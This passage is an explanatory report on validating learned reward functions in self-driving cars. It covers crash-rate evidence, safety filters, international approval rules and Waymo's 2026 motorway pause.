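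Near misses and hard braking happen more often than crashes, so they give an earlier warning. But developers need to know how these events relate to crashes, and a new reward can change that relationship. For example, a reward that makes the car follow at a steady half-second gap may reduce hard braking but make a crash more likely when the vehicle ahead stops suddenly.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles the car's later use. Three million km on quiet suburban roads are poor evidence about city centres, and crash-free kilometres with a safety driver don't show that the car would have avoided crashes on its own, because the driver may have prevented one.

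### What survives a change of weights

New weights do not change the brakes, the sensors or the fixed constraints, so earlier tests of those parts remain useful. Evidence about how the car drives is harder to reuse. Engineers can start by examining the scenes where the old and new weights select different stored candidates.

Suppose a car has driven 3 million km without a crash, and the new weights change its driving on 1% of that distance. The old test still covers the other 99%. But if the car crashes once per 10,000 km in the scenes where its driving changed, that adds one crash per million km of total driving, which is the entire permitted rate.

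The changed scenes make up 1% of the distance driven. To keep their contribution to a tenth of the limit, the car must crash less than once per 100,000 km in those scenes. Showing this takes 300,000 crash-free kilometres in such scenes, or 30 million km of ordinary driving. Testing the scenes directly, in simulation or on a track, is far quicker. However, stored candidates may not reveal all of them, because a different choice can bring the car into situations it never reached with the old weights.

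If a network produces new weights in every planning cycle, the test stays valid until someone retrains the network.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN working party on automated vehicles regarded new versions of AI software as subject to approval if the software matters for the vehicle's approval. In comments on the draft UN rules, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, stressed that safety claims must remain valid as the software changes. Neither source gives a formula for how many kilometres driven before an update still count as evidence.

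### Constraints outside the reward

A fixed constraint changes what developers have to prove about the reward. In DriveIRL's safety filter, the car follows a candidate trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The candidate passes if the car never comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Ignoring the filter's limit on jerk, the car needs 60 m to stop and the vehicle ahead needs 32 m. The filter therefore requires a gap of about 29 m, or two seconds. If the learned reward favours a one-second gap, the car never gets that close as long as the filter works and has other candidates to choose from. Developers then no longer have to prove that the reward itself avoids short gaps, but they have to establish several other things:

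- The filter rejects every trajectory that is unsafe under its own assumptions.
- Those assumptions hold on the road, including that the sensors detect the vehicle ahead.
- At least one acceptable trajectory always remains.
- The reward makes acceptable choices among the trajectories that pass.

Engineers can check the first of these mathematically. The others need evidence from driving, and the last still includes most questions of style and law. DriveIRL's filter checks for collisions, so it would let a car roll through a stop sign at an empty intersection.

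The failure rates of the reward and the filter cannot simply be multiplied, because both rely on the same sensors. Suppose the reward favours a dangerous trajectory once per 1,000 km and the filter misses one such trajectory in 1,000. If these failures were independent, the car would make one dangerous choice per million km. But if 1% of the reward's dangerous choices happen because the car has not detected an object, and the filter misses all of those, the rate is at least one per 100,000 km, ten times higher.

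The filter can also affect learning. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed candidates that might be unsafe before selecting one to stand in for the human drive. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. A change to the constraints may therefore require engineers to retrain and retest the reward, even if nobody meant to alter the reward.

A good result for the whole car does not validate the reward. A car might complete a million kilometres safely because the filter rejected the manoeuvre with the highest reward thousands of times. That car may be fit for the road, but the same reward would be dangerous in a car with a weaker filter. A poor result does not show that the reward is wrong either, because another part of the car may be at fault.

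Engineers can separate the two by recording how often the filter rejects the highest-scoring candidate and by running the planner in simulation with the filter off. In the Las Vegas simulations, switching off the filter nearly tripled the tailgating rate, which suggests that the filter was correcting the learned reward fairly often.

### What approval rules ask for

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also apply in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

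UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185 better, because the United Nations (2026) sent out formal notice of it on 30 July and countries have six months to object.

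According to UN News, manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their test environments are credible, monitor their vehicles in use and store safety data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum crash rate.

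The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk under the conditions it is meant for. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the manufacturer has to argue its case with quantified evidence because a general requirement, such as not causing foreseeable and preventable collisions, comes without a strict measure.

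For a learned reward, one claim in the safety case might be that the car keeps a safe distance in traffic. The evidence could include the mathematical check of the filter, the distances the car kept in simulation and on the road, and a braking test on a track. A separate claim would be that the reward never scores a collision above an available safe trajectory. Preference tests and automated searches would be the evidence for it. If the manufacturer changed the weights, it could see which claims depended on them.

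The manufacturer also has to explain what it means by a "competent and careful" driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets the manufacturer use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or both, and does not rank these options in advance. If the manufacturer uses data on human drivers, it must select and interpret the data appropriately. Comparisons with recorded driving could therefore be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer would have to justify its choice of drivers.

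Consumer Reports objects that comparing a car with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warns that, without an independent review of the safety case, the manufacturer decides whether its own car is safe enough. This is a serious problem for a learned reward, because the manufacturer could choose the recordings, the distance measure and the pass mark, and then report that the car passed.

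The European Union's regulation for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car whose learned reward led it to make rolling stops, as the average driver does, could fail the traffic-law requirement even if it never caused a crash.

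The US federal government does not approve automated driving systems before sale. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its own regulations, though the text may influence what regulators expect. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes under a standing order, and in 2026 it asked to renew the programme with reduced requirements. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the distance driven as well, because calculating a crash rate requires both figures. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), invited comments on the topics in July.

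California has stronger powers over access to its roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It can also restrict a company's operations when it finds a danger.

Two technical standards help manufacturers build the safety argument. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as covering risks from a system's performance limits and from foreseeable misuse. A badly learned reward fits that description because it can make the car behave dangerously even when no part has failed. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover, including machine learning, but does not set a maximum crash rate.

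None of the UN draft requirements that Sidley, Consumer Reports and NHTSA describe concerns a learned reward or a particular driving style. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), a University of Warwick expert calls the adopted rules technology-neutral. The draft does contain a statement about AI, which an industry proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) seeks to clarify. Consumer Reports mentions a requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, which may be the closest to driving style and could count against a car that drives far too cautiously. The British Act also regulates how the car drives and lets the manufacturer choose the objective.

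### Waymo's motorway pause

Waymo was already running a commercial driverless service when it had to stop using motorways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian motorway. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic in San Francisco. Similar incidents had occurred in May. On 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

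Waymo paused commercial motorway rides nationwide on the same day. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company kept testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel, which amounts to going back two stages. California's restrictions will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

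ABC News does not link the incidents to a reward function. The cars might have failed to recognise the construction zones, relied on an outdated map or misjudged which lanes were open. The planner might also have given too little weight to staying out of the zones. Outsiders cannot tell from the published facts which explanation is right.

Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have raised its crash rate. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) contrasts the company's claim of a low crash rate with the regulator's finding. Both can be true. Suppose construction zones make up 0.1% of the distance a fleet drives. Three million crash-free kilometres then include only 3,000 km in such zones, which puts an upper bound on the crash rate there of one per 1,000 km.

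The incident with three cars also shows why crashes in a fleet may not be independent, although the simple formula assumes they are. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the next version of the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A learned reward needs such a plan as much as any other shared software does, and the plan needs to include a tested set of older weights that the cars can return to. The Las Vegas test could not have revealed a problem in construction zones, because the operator had to take over whenever the car came to one.
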